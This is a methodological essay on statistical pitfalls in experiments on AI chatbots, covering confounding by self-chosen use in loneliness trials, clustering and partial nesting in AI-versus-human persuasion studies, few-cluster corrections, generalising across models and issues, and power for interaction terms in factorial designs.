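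Random assignment makes the trial's nine cells comparable, but each participant decided how long to talk. The link between use and loneliness is therefore a correlation, as it would be in a survey. It could arise because lonely people talk to a chatbot more. The trial can't establish the claim that opened Fortune's (2025) coverage of the research, "ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier."

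Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't fully solve this, because the starting score measures loneliness imperfectly, so part of the link between loneliness and use remains. Suppose the chatbot has no effect and nobody's true loneliness changes during the month. Lonelier people use it more (a correlation of 0.3), and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, meaning 80% of the variance in its scores reflects real differences. With 981 people, heavier users would still seem to end up lonelier after the adjustment, typically by 2.9 standard errors (p ≈ 0.003).

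Analysing each person's change in loneliness would remove this bias, but not bias caused by events during the trial. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and start talking to the chatbot for longer.

Adjusting for use can also distort the comparison between randomised conditions. In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues adjusted for daily use when estimating the effects of the conditions, although use differed between conditions. In a hypothetical trial, half the participants in each condition score 60 for loneliness and half score 40, and no chatbot changes this. With text, the lonelier half talk for 10 minutes a day and the others for 5. An engaging voice adds 5 minutes for everyone. Among people who talk for 10 minutes, text users therefore score 60 and voice users 40, so the voice appears to reduce loneliness by 20 points. Without the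 adjustment, the difference is correctly zero. The first version of the paper reported an advantage for the engaging voice and the revised version doesn't, though other choices in the analysis may also explain the change.

Self-chosen use causes the same difficulty in studies without random assignment. 404 Media describes one that surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and linked higher chatbot use with more loneliness. A survey of US adults by Perlis and colleagues, summarised by Harvard Kennedy School, linked daily AI use with depressive symptoms. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* analysed survey data to imitate a randomised trial. Frequent users' later depression scores differed from other people's by −0.18 points (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59). This method can balance only characteristics that the survey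 recorded, and just 16% of the original participants returned for follow-up.

Researchers could study the effects of heavy use by randomly assigning some people to 5 minutes a day and others to 30. They would then compare the two groups as assigned, including people who ignored the instructions.

A trial also needs a group without a chatbot to show whether chatbots affect loneliness, and Fang and colleagues didn't have one. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 new university students spent two weeks texting another student, talking with a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. With about 99 people per group, a simple comparison has 80% power only for differences of at least 0.4 standard deviations, so the chatbot could still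 have helped or harmed slightly.

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults in which talking to a chatbot appeared to leave people lonelier. This is consistent with the lack of differences between Fang and colleagues' nine conditions, because if any chatbot use makes people slightly lonelier, it would do so in all of them.

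### What else changes during a trial

A short trial may end before the novelty wears off. The gap in engagingness that Kirk and colleagues measured shrank by 0.36 points per session. Over five sessions it would have fallen from 11 points to about 9.6, and a trial as short as the one in *Tailored to you* could easily have missed that decline.

The time between sessions matters too, because people forget, and a mood can last from one day to the next. In *Tailored to you*, each session opened at noon and closed at 10 the next morning, so consecutive sessions could be anywhere from about two to 46 hours apart. Comparisons between conditions remain fair if the gaps vary similarly in each, but "one session later" can mean a different amount of time for each participant. To separate the number of sessions from the passage of time, researchers could randomly assign people to have five sessions in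 a week or in a month.

Participants can also use other chatbots between sessions. A third of the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year. Suppose a quarter of participants already talk to a warm chatbot at home and the study's version makes no difference to them. A 4-point effect on everyone else then averages 3 points across the whole sample. Akbulut and colleagues checked that their results held up after adjusting for how often people used AI, but they asked about usual use before the first session. They therefore can't tell from the answers whether people in the control group were getting personalised advice from another chatbot during the week. Researchers should ask about outside use at every session.

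An update to the chatbot during the trial can look like an effect of time. If everyone starts on the same Monday and an update two weeks later raises trust by 3 points, trust will seem to take two weeks to develop. Staggered start dates help because the update then reaches some people in their third session and others in their fifteenth, so the analyst can separate the effects of calendar date and session number. Kirk and colleagues avoided the problem by using a model with released weights, Llama-3.1-70B, though it was much smaller than the leading models. Staggering doesn't solve the problem if an update changes only one condition, such as the engaging voice. The researchers would then have tested two treatments under that condition and would need to report the results before and after the update separately.

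## Persuasion experiments with live partners: which groups to cluster by

When a participant's partner is a person instead of a chatbot, the partner becomes another source of clustering. Some persuaders do better than others with most participants, so fifty conversations with one persuader are weaker evidence about persuaders in general than one conversation with each of fifty persuaders. If participants also take part several times, every conversation belongs to two clusters, the participant's and the persuader's.

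### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy proposal, such as raising the state pension age, from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a persuader for two to ten turns and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. In the fourth experiment, participants decided after the conversation how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

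The human persuaders ranged from random members of an online panel to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The selected laypeople came from roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The coached debaters were 43 of the elite debaters who returned and spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written in their place. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm.

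| Human persuaders | Persuaders | Conversations | Effect compared with control | AI's advantage (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 1,108 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 993 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached debaters | 43 | 1,081 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Canvassers, attitudes | 19 | 975 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
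| Canvassers, donations (pence) | 18 | 1,020 | 6.4 | 10.8 (6.4 to 15.1) |

Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters, but limiting the AI to the debaters' average message length and reply time (about 51 words and 92 seconds) reduced its advantage over the coached debaters to 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). This suggests that the AI was more persuasive because it delivered more information, although the experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed because the restriction changed both. Adjusting for the number of factual claims in each conversation also removed the AI's advantage over humans. But the researchers didn't randomise that number, so this evidence has the same weakness as adjusting for how long people chose to use a chatbot.

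Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 17.2 pence per participant and the canvassers an extra 6.4 pence, a ratio of 2.7. The true ratio could be much smaller or much larger, because the confidence interval for the canvassers runs from 0 to 12.8 pence. The difference of 10.8 pence is a more reliable summary.

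### The model, term by term

For the three attitude experiments, the researchers used this mixed-effects model:

final attitude = starting attitude + issue + group + earlier conversations + persuader's own intercept + participant's own intercept + noise

The starting attitude accounts for differences that existed before the conversation. The issue term allows final attitudes to be higher on some of the ten proposals than on others. The group term estimates the result of interest, which is the average effect of each kind of persuader compared with the control conversation. Participants could take part up to five times, on a different issue each time, so the model also includes the number of conversations they had already had.

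These four terms are fixed effects, so the conclusions apply to the issues and groups in the study. The two intercepts are random effects, so the model treats the persuaders and participants as draws from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies.

The random intercepts are crossed, because one persuader talks to many participants and one participant may talk to several persuaders. (Participants averaged about four conversations each in these three experiments.) Turns are nested within conversations, since each turn belongs to only one. The simplest repair for dependent data, calculating one average per participant, doesn't work with crossed groups because participants who met the same persuader still resemble each other. Averages per persuader are also dependent, since different persuaders may have talked to the same participants.

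### Nineteen canvassers and 975 conversations

In the third experiment, 19 canvassers held 975 conversations, about 51 each. The amount of information in these conversations depends on how much canvassers differ in skill. The table assumes that final attitudes have a standard deviation of 18 points after adjustment for the fixed effects, and that the comparison group is 1,000 independent AI conversations. These assumptions roughly reproduce the published confidence interval.

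| Standard deviation between canvassers | ICC | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error of AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 0.0015 | 1.08 | 906 | 0.83 |
| 1.8 points | 0.01 | 1.50 | 649 | 0.91 |
| 4.0 points | 0.05 | 3.52 | 277 | 1.22 |

Human persuaders in the first two experiments differed by a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. If canvassers are that similar, clustering by persuader hardly matters.

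The true spread may be larger, though. Chance alone would make the averages of 19 equally skilled canvassers differ by about 2.5 points, which makes real differences hard to see. Even if the estimated spread from the canvassers' data were 0.7 points, its 95% confidence interval would extend to almost 3 points.

The tournament also suggests larger differences, at least among laypeople. Its winners were 2.5 points more persuasive than random laypeople. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so if selection explains the whole gain, the standard deviation among laypeople must be at least 1.4 points. Some of the gain may have come from practice and better pay. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a 0.09% chance that a new selected layperson would beat the AI, which under a normal distribution implies a spread of about 2 points among selected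 laypeople.

The main result doesn't depend on how this is settled, because even with a spread of 4 points, the AI's 5.9-point advantage would be 4.8 standard errors.

### Who is the persuader when the persuader is an AI?

Medical statisticians have long dealt with trials in which only one group is clustered, a design they call partial nesting. *Recommendations for the analysis of individually randomised controlled trials with clustering* (Flight, Allison and colleagues, 2016) points out that patients who share a health professional may have similar outcomes because of that professional's skill or enthusiasm, while patients in the control group may have nobody in common.

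The persuasion experiments have a similar structure. Human conversations cluster by persuader, but thousands of AI conversations come from a few AI models. Every row of data needs a persuader label for the statistical model, and the main text doesn't give the label used for the AI conversations. There could have been one label per conversation, one per AI model, or one for all AI conversations.

The choice matters because the model assumes that all persuaders vary by the same amount. If all AI conversations share a label, the model treats them as the work of one persuader, who might be unusually good or bad, and adds this uncertainty to the AI's average. With the same assumptions as before and three AI models, as in the third experiment, the standard error of the AI's advantage over canvassers would be:

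| Treatment of AI conversations | Persuaders differ by 0.7 points | Persuaders differ by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| No persuader term, or one label per conversation | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| One label per model | 0.92 | 1.48 |
| One label for all AI | 1.08 | 2.21 |

The published standard error is about 0.82, so the worst case in the table can't have happened. Any extra uncertainty from shared labels would also have made the evidence for AI look weaker than it was.

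Giving each AI conversation its own label carries a different risk. Candlish, Teare and colleagues (2018), in *Appropriate statistical methods for analysing partially nested randomised controlled trials*, simulated 1,440 versions of a trial with one clustered group. With a separate label for each control patient, the false positive rate depended heavily on whether outcomes varied more in one group than in the other, because the model counted some of that difference as variation between clusters. With one label for the whole control group, the test never produced a false positive, which Candlish and colleagues attribute to their small-sample correction. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't use such a correction, so that exact result wouldn't apply to their analysis.

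Candlish and colleagues recommend a model that switches the cluster term on only in the clustered group and lets each group have its own amount of noise. Its false positive rate averaged 4.4%, and the choice of label made almost no difference. For the persuasion data, this would mean:

final attitude = fixed effects + (persuader's own intercept, for human persuaders only) + participant's own intercept + noise that may differ between humans and AI

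Hackenburg and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers can fit this version and compare the standard errors.

### Could any individual beat the AI?

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each human was. The highest of the 318 estimates from the first two experiments was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was 4 points below the AI's average.

This is weaker evidence about individuals than it seems. The model pulls these estimates towards the group average, as in the reanalysis of METR's developers, and it pulls harder when people appear to differ little and have few conversations each. The coached debaters had about 25 conversations each. With a spread of 0.7 points between debaters and noise of 18 points per conversation, the model keeps only 0.49/(0.49 + 324/25), or about 4%, of a debater's deviation from the average. If a debater's results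 were 10 points better than the other coached debaters', the model would place that debater less than half a point above them. The highest estimate, 9.9, is barely above the coached debaters' average of 9.7, as this calculation would predict.

The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without this shrinkage. Three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. They say chance would produce about 16, but that assumes every human was exactly as persuasive as the AI. Humans were several points worse on average, so we should expect fewer. The test could also easily miss someone who really was more persuasive than the AI. Random laypeople had about eight conversations each, so a layperson would have needed to beat the AI by about 10 points to reach significance.

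The experiments are strong evidence that AI is more persuasive than the average member of each group. To find out whether a few exceptional people can match it, researchers would have to pick the most promising persuaders from these data and have each hold several hundred new conversations.

### Two views on which groups to cluster by

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that whether to cluster depends on the study's design. It recommends clustering if the researchers sampled some clusters from a larger population or assigned treatments to whole clusters. If they did neither, it recommends against clustering, even if people in the same group resemble each other and clustering would change the standard errors.

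Economists have commonly taken a more cautious approach. Abadie and colleagues quote a survey by Cameron and Miller, who describe a consensus for using larger clusters until there are too few of them. On this view, adjusting for clustering when it isn't needed does little harm.

Abadie and colleagues showed that clustering can make standard errors too large by simulating a population of ten million people in 100 groups. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half the groups and lowered it by 1 in the others, so its average effect was zero. They sampled people at random from all 100 groups and assigned the treatment person by person. In one sample, the standard error was 0.100 with clustering and less than 0.01 without it. Over 10,000 samples, the unclustered standard errors gave accurate confidence intervals, while the clustered ones gave intervals that were much too wide.

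The right standard error depends on whether the researchers want to describe only these 100 groups or groups like them. The clustered standard error is correct for describing groups like them. If the 100 groups were a sample from thousands, the average effect in a new set of 100 would vary by about 1/√100, or 0.1.

The platform randomised participants one by one, so a claim about these 19 canvassers doesn't require clustering by canvasser, but a claim about professional canvassers in general does, because the sample includes only some of them. Psychologists often reach the same conclusion more simply, by including a random effect for everything they want to generalise over.

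The views differ more over groups that were neither sampled nor assigned to conditions as whole units. For example, people from the same part of the UK may have similar opinions about immigration. If the researchers recruited from every region and randomised within each, Abadie and colleagues would not cluster by region. An analyst following the cautious approach might, and would then have to estimate the uncertainty from only about a dozen clusters. Abadie and colleagues seem right here, because randomisation already prevents regional differences from systematically favouring one condition.

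### Cluster-robust errors or a mixed-effects model

Both methods can handle crossed clusters. The two-way version of cluster-robust standard errors adds the uncertainty from persuaders to the uncertainty from participants and subtracts the part counted twice. Like the one-way version, it allows for effects that vary between participants without a random slope.

The mixed-effects model estimates how much persuaders differ, which helps researchers decide how many to recruit next time. It also works better with modest numbers of clusters, if its assumptions are roughly right.

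When all AI conversations share one cluster label, a mixed-effects model can overstate the uncertainty in the AI's average, as shown above, while cluster-robust standard errors leave that uncertainty out entirely. The cluster-robust formula sums each cluster's deviations from its group average, and those deviations cancel out exactly when the group is a single cluster. In the canvasser example, this would reduce the standard error from 0.83 to about 0.60. An analyst who wants to describe the particular models tested can avoid the problem by making each AI conversation its own cluster or by clustering those conversations by participant.

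### When there are only a few clusters

Cluster-robust standard errors are unreliable with few clusters for two reasons. They measure how far clusters lie from an average calculated from the same clusters, which makes the clusters look more alike than they are. The estimate of variation between clusters is also imprecise, so by chance it is sometimes far too small and produces a significant result.

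The size of the error is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose each of k equally large clusters provides one estimate of an effect that is really zero on average, and the analyst uses the uncorrected standard error with the usual threshold of 1.96:

| Number of clusters | False positive rate | Correct threshold, after correcting the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 4.30 |
| 6 | 13% | 2.57 |
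| 19 | 7% | 2.10 |
| 50 | 6% | 2.01 |

To correct for this, the analyst multiplies the estimated variance by k/(k − 1) and takes the threshold from a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. When clusters differ in size or the model is more complicated, the Satterthwaite method estimates suitable degrees of freedom from the data.

Hackenburg and colleagues used the normal distribution's threshold of 1.96 throughout. This matters little for the 19 canvassers, because a threshold of 2.10 would widen the confidence interval for the AI's advantage only from 4.3–7.5 to about 4.2–7.6.

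Corrections help less with fewer clusters. In the simulations by Candlish and colleagues, the recommended model was too conservative when there were three to six small clusters and an ICC of 0.05 or less, and it tended to give too many false positives when the ICC was 0.3. They found no ideal method for very few, small clusters with a low ICC. They cite earlier simulations by Baldwin and colleagues, who advised having at least eight clusters and preferably 16. Three or six clusters rarely gave 80% power, so even a perfect correction would leave most such studies underpowered.

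### Ten issues as a sample

Researchers sample both participants and the stimuli they respond to, such as words, photographs or stories. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised studies that tested many people on a few words and then drew conclusions about language in general. A new set of words might give a different result, and testing more people on the old words wouldn't reveal this. Judd, Westfall and Kenny made a similar argument about social psychology in 2012 and recommended crossed random effects for participants and stimuli.

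In a persuasion experiment, the stimuli include the issues, the AI models and the instructions given to them. If AI's advantage varies between issues with a standard deviation of τ₁ and between models with a standard deviation of τ₂, then with q issues and k models:

variance of AI's average advantage ≈ τ₁²/q + τ₂²/k + sampling error

Recruiting more participants reduces only the last term. The model used by Hackenburg and colleagues includes issue as a fixed effect, which adjusts for differences in average attitudes across issues but doesn't allow the AI's advantage to vary by issue.

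They did estimate that advantage separately for each issue, and it ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. A range of 6.6 among ten values suggests a standard deviation of about 2.1, some of which is due to chance. If the ten issues were a random sample, the 95% margin of error for the average issue would be about 2.26 × 2.1/√10, or 1.5 points. The average advantage was several times larger than that, so the result doesn't depend on treating the issues as fixed.

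However, the debaters voted for the issues they expected to argue most persuasively, so the issues were not random. The vote probably favoured the humans, or at least the debaters, so it is unlikely to explain the AI's success. But the size of the AI's advantage may be different on other issues.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used a much broader sample. According to *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, it covered 19 models, more than 700 political issues and over 76,000 participants. With 700 issues, a standard deviation of 2.1 points between issues would add less than 0.1 points to the standard error. Hackenburg and colleagues had a good reason to use fewer issues in the later study, because human persuaders need time to prepare.

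### Seven models and two issues

The attitude experiments used several AI models, all of which were instructed to persuade by providing information. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) focuses on differences between models. Its two experiments included 19,145 participants and seven models but only two issues, the US minimum wage and college tuition fees for illegal immigrants.

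In their first experiment, conversations with AI raised support for lower tuition fees by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The four models had these effects, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.4 points:

| Model | Tuition fees | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |

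Claude ranked first on both issues, while GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 were the bottom two on both, in opposite orders. The standard deviation across models was about 1.8 points on each issue, part of which is sampling error. All four models beat the video by at least 5 points, so the conclusion that AI was more effective doesn't depend on one unusually good model. However, the researchers used only one video to represent human campaigning, and a video of 30 to 60 seconds isn't much like a seven-turn conversation.

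The choice of model mattered more for a different question, whether AI persuades better when instructed to rely on information. The earlier 19-model study had found that these instructions helped, but Chen and colleagues used the same instructions and found almost no difference on average. The estimates for Claude, Gemini and Grok rose by 0.7 to 1.8 points, all within the range of chance, while the estimate for GPT-4.1 fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points. A rough test of whether the instructions affected all four models equally gives a p-value of about 0.03. Researchers who had tested only GPT-4.1 might have concluded that these instructions make AI less persuasive.

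If the information instructions weakened the GPT models in the experiments comparing AI with expert humans, as they did GPT-4.1, the AI average would understate what those models could do with other instructions.

### What "AI persuades better" can mean

With only a few models, a confidence interval is much wider if the claim is about AI models in general than if it is about those particular models. If models' effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, treating the models as a random sample adds a margin of error of 5.0 points with three models, 2.1 with six and 1.0 with 19, even with unlimited participants. Three models would barely be enough to show that the average AI model beats canvassers, although the data are strong evidence that these three did.

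In *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022), Tal Yarkoni argued that this problem affects much of psychology. Researchers make broad claims, but their statistical models treat most features of the experiment as fixed, so they report too little uncertainty for those claims. He urged researchers to model more of these features as random or make narrower claims.

Lakens, Uygun Tunç and Tunç replied that nobody can sample from the universe of all possible ways to test a psychological idea, because nobody can define it. This objection is strong for AI models, because researchers choose well-known models that are available at the time, and the next model may be unlike any of them. Models are also related to one another. Hackenburg and colleagues used six models from four companies in the attitude experiments, and Chen and colleagues tested seven from the same four. If a company's models share training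 methods, each study has closer to four independent examples than six or seven.

A random effect for models can't fix this. But the differences between the tested models are still useful, because if four current models differ by several points, a fifth could easily do so too. Publishing an estimate for each model lets readers see how much the models vary without assuming that they are a random sample.

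One model is enough for some purposes. A regulator worried about political manipulation may only need to know whether any available system can out-persuade experts, since a campaign would presumably use the best one. The best score among several models tends to be too high, so researchers should retest that model with new participants. Hackenburg and colleagues did so in their donation experiment, which used only Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in their earlier studies. The result is good evidence of how well that model raises money for that charity, but much weaker evidence about AI fundraising in general.

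The human canvassers all came from one firm, and they had to type, whereas canvassing usually involves speaking to people. Even a random effect that adjusted perfectly for differences between canvassers couldn't show how another firm's staff would have done, or how these canvassers would have done if they had spoken to people.

Researchers who do want to generalise can often improve the design by using more models or canvassers, with few or no extra participants. If models differ by 2 points, 1,000 conversations with one model estimate the average model's effect with a standard error of about 2.1 points. Dividing the same conversations among ten models reduces it to about 0.85. Adding human persuaders takes more work, because each new canvasser has to be recruited and briefed, but it improves precision in the same way. At an ICC of 0.05, 975 conversations shared among 39 canvassers instead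 of 19 would be worth about 443 independent conversations instead of 277.

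## Persuasion experiments with several factors: too many interaction terms

Persuasion researchers often vary several features of a conversation at once. They may randomly assign people to a human or an AI persuader, tell only some persuaders about the person they are talking to, and choose topics on which people have weak or strong opinions. Each of these features is a factor, and an experiment that combines versions of different factors has a factorial design. A 2 × 2 design has two factors with two versions each, which gives four combinations, or cells.

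Varying several factors in one experiment lets researchers study several questions with the same participants. But the number of interaction terms grows quickly with each added factor, and a sample large enough to show that AI persuades people is often too small to show when it persuades them better.

### Main effects and interactions

Suppose 900 people, 225 per cell, debate a policy with a human or an AI, and half of the persuaders receive a profile of the participant. Afterwards, average support for the policy on a scale from 0 to 100 is:

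| Persuader | No profile | Profile | Effect of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| AI | 54 | 60 | +6 |
| AI's advantage | +4 | +8 | |

A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the versions of the other. AI's advantage is 4 points without a profile and 8 with one, so the main effect of AI is 6. The main effect of the profile is 4, the average of its two effects, 2 and 6.

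The two-way interaction is the difference between the differences, or 8 − 4 = 4 points. Comparing the effects of the profile gives the same answer, 6 − 2 = 4. The profile helps AI by 4 points more than it helps humans.

A three-way interaction is the amount by which a two-way interaction changes with a third factor. Suppose the 4-point interaction in the table is for topics on which people have weak opinions. If the interaction is only 1 point for topics on which they have strong opinions, the three-way interaction is 3 points. Three factors with two versions each have three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. Five such factors have ten two-way interactions and 16 that involve three or more factors.

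### Why interactions need larger samples

Let N be the number of participants, divided equally among the four cells, and s the standard deviation of the outcome within a cell. Each cell's average has a variance of s²/(N/4), or 4s²/N. A main effect is the average of two cells minus the average of the other two, so each cell counts by half, which divides its variance by four. The interaction adds and subtracts all four cells at full weight:

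variance of a main effect = 4 × ¼ × 4s²/N = 4s²/N, so its standard error is 2s/√N

variance of the interaction = 4 × 4s²/N = 16s²/N, so its standard error is 4s/√N

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice that of a main effect, and it doubles again for a three-way interaction. With 900 participants and a standard deviation of 25 points:

| Effect | Standard error | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
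|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Two-way interaction | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| Three-way interaction | 6.7 | 18.7 |

In the debate example, the main effect of the profile and the interaction are both 4 points, but the experiment has 67% power to detect the main effect and 22% power to detect the interaction.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction as large as a main effect takes four times as many participants, and detecting an interaction half as large takes sixteen times as many. If 900 people are just enough to detect a main effect of 4.7 points, an interaction of 4.7 points requires 3,600 and one of 2.3 points requires 14,400. This is one reason to expect interactions to replicate less often than single-factor effects, as psychology's replication projects found.

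How large an interaction is likely to be depends on whether the second factor weakens an effect, removes it or reverses it:

| AI's advantage without and with a profile | Main effect | Interaction | Sample needed for the interaction, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 6 | 4 | 9 times as large |
| 0 and 8 | 4 | 8 | The same |
| −4 and 8 | 2 | 12 | One ninth |

Researchers who expect AI to have no advantage without a profile can therefore test that idea with an ordinary sample. But when they compare two sensible ways of persuading people, both will probably work to some extent, and detecting the interaction will require a larger sample.

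### Three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that supported a candidate in a national election. In the United States, the researchers randomly assigned the candidate (Harris or Trump) and whether the conversation focused on the policy issue or the personal characteristic that mattered most to the participant. Participants rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) before and after the conversation.

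In Canada and Poland, everyone discussed a policy issue, and the second factor was the AI's strategy. One version had to avoid facts and evidence. In Poland, another version did not personalise its arguments, and a third received no specific instructions on how to persuade. Both experiments also varied the AI model. The table shows how far apart people ended up after talking with AIs that supported opposing candidates:

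| Election | Participants | Standard instructions (95% confidence interval) | No facts or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | – |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 4.2 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 2.2 |

Each figure combines a push towards one candidate with a push towards the other, so a single conversation moved people by about half that much on average.

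In the US experiment, the gap was about 3.8 points when the conversation was about policy and 1.9 when it was about personality. The interaction is the difference between these gaps, 1.9 points (p = 0.035). Its standard error is 0.88, twice that of the main effect, as expected from the rule for interactions. The published regression table instead lists the interaction as 0.93 with a standard error of 0.44, the same as the main effect's, because the researchers standardised the focus variable. The coefficient in the table therefore covers only half the distance between personality and policy.

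An experiment of this precision has 80% power only for interactions of at least 2.5 points, almost as large as the main effect. If the true interaction were 1 point, about 21% of such experiments would find a significant interaction, and those significant estimates would average 2.2 points. The published estimate of 1.9 points could therefore easily be too high.

Lin and colleagues' estimates would have been much less precise if they had not asked for people's preferences beforehand. Their model explains 94% of the variance in final preferences, mostly because starting preferences predict final ones so well. Without the starting scores, they would have needed about 37,000 participants to get the same standard errors. For a study of attitudes, asking the outcome question twice may be the cheapest way to gain power for interactions.

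The Polish experiment shows how little we can learn from a non-significant interaction. The AI that did not personalise its arguments was 1.6 points less persuasive than the standard one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.0 points less to 2.9 points more. Personalisation could therefore account for more than half of the standard AI's 9.9-point effect or for none of it. In their reply to referees, Lin and colleagues say that personalisation is not necessary for a large effect. The data support this, because the impersonal AI still had an effect of about 8.4 points, but they don't show that personalisation makes no difference. The evidence about facts is much clearer, because removing them reduced the effect by 7.7 points (3.7 to 11.8).

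### An "overstuffed" model

In the published *Peer Review File*, the referees Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu called the US model "a bit overstuffed". They wanted a simpler regression with three terms: the AI's candidate, the participant's starting preference and the interaction between the two. Adding the focus of the conversation (policy or personality) raises the number to seven, including a three-way interaction. Nai and Vargiu argued that this distracted from the main question, whether talking with the AI changes people's preferences, and that a simpler model would be more powerful. They also thought the paper gave too little reason for comparing policy with personality.

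Lin and colleagues kept the model, which they had preregistered, but added an explanation of why the comparison was interesting. The interaction between candidate and focus was significant, although the three-way interaction was not (p = 0.77). In the next round, Nai and Vargiu accepted the model because it was preregistered and the explanation was clearer.

The referees' criticism of the presentation was reasonable, but a simpler model would hardly have increased statistical power. The four cells were nearly equal, with 559 to 590 people each, and the standardised focus variable had a mean of zero. Under these conditions, removing the extra terms barely changes the main effect or its standard error.

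Coding a factor as 0 and 1 makes the coefficients easier to misread. In the Canadian experiment, the researchers coded the standard strategy as 0 and the version without facts as 1. The coefficient for the candidate, 10.0 (standard error 1.3), is therefore the effect under the standard strategy alone. The main effect, averaged over both strategies, is about 7.1 (standard error 0.9). A reader who took the coefficient for the main effect would overstate both the effect and its standard error.

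The interaction was worth keeping because it was preregistered, not because it was significant. If researchers keep only the significant interactions, the ones they report will tend to be exaggerated. Lin and colleagues also left the personality version out of the Canadian and Polish experiments because the policy version had worked better in the US. This was a sensible use of participants, but the later experiments can't confirm that difference.

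Nai and Vargiu suggested another simplification, measuring how far each participant moved towards the candidate the AI supported. The advantage of policy over personality would then be a main effect instead of an interaction, which would make the results easier to read. It wouldn't add power, because the estimate would fall from about 1.9 to 0.9 points and its standard error from 0.88 to 0.44, leaving the p-value about the same.

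Another referee wanted corrections for the number of tests, which a later section covers.

### From four cells to more than two hundred

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) used a 2 × 2 × 3 design with 900 participants. The experiment varied whether each participant debated a human or GPT-4, whether the opponent had personal information about the participant, and whether people's opinions on the topic were weak, moderate or strong.

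The experiment's best-known result is that GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%) compared with a human without it. This comparison changes two factors at once, as does comparing 60 with 50 in the first table. It is good evidence that this combination persuades people, but it doesn't separate AI's advantage from the effect of the information.

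To show that GPT-4 makes better use of personal information than humans do, researchers must test the interaction between the type of persuader (GPT-4 or human) and access to that information. Judging by the width of the published interval, the experiment had 80% power only if the information multiplied GPT-4's odds of persuading someone by about twice as much as it multiplied a human's. Testing whether this interaction depends on the strength of people's opinions would be even harder.

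*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the study of 19 models and 707 political issues, was much larger. Its 76,977 participants were 42,357 different people, because some took part in more than one of its three experiments. Yet its cells were no larger than those of the Canadian experiment:

| Experiment | Participants | Cells | Average number per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | 12 | 75 |
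| Lin and colleagues, US | 2,306 | 4 | 577 |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada | 1,530 | 12 | 128 |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | 2,118 | 16 | 132 |
| *The Levers*, first experiment | 29,560 | At least 208 | Less than 143 |

The figure of 208 counts the combinations of 13 models and eight persuasion strategies, each with or without personalisation. It excludes the issues and the control group.

The small cells do little harm because *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* mostly compares averages over many cells. For example, the researchers compared all personalised conversations with all others, whatever the model and strategy, and found that personalisation added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64). Telling the AI to rely on information added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

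The researchers also preregistered a few interactions. They tested whether the information strategy helped GPT-4.5 and a newer version of GPT-4o more than it helped an older GPT-4o, and it did. These tests are much easier to interpret than a search through every combination of model, strategy and personalisation.

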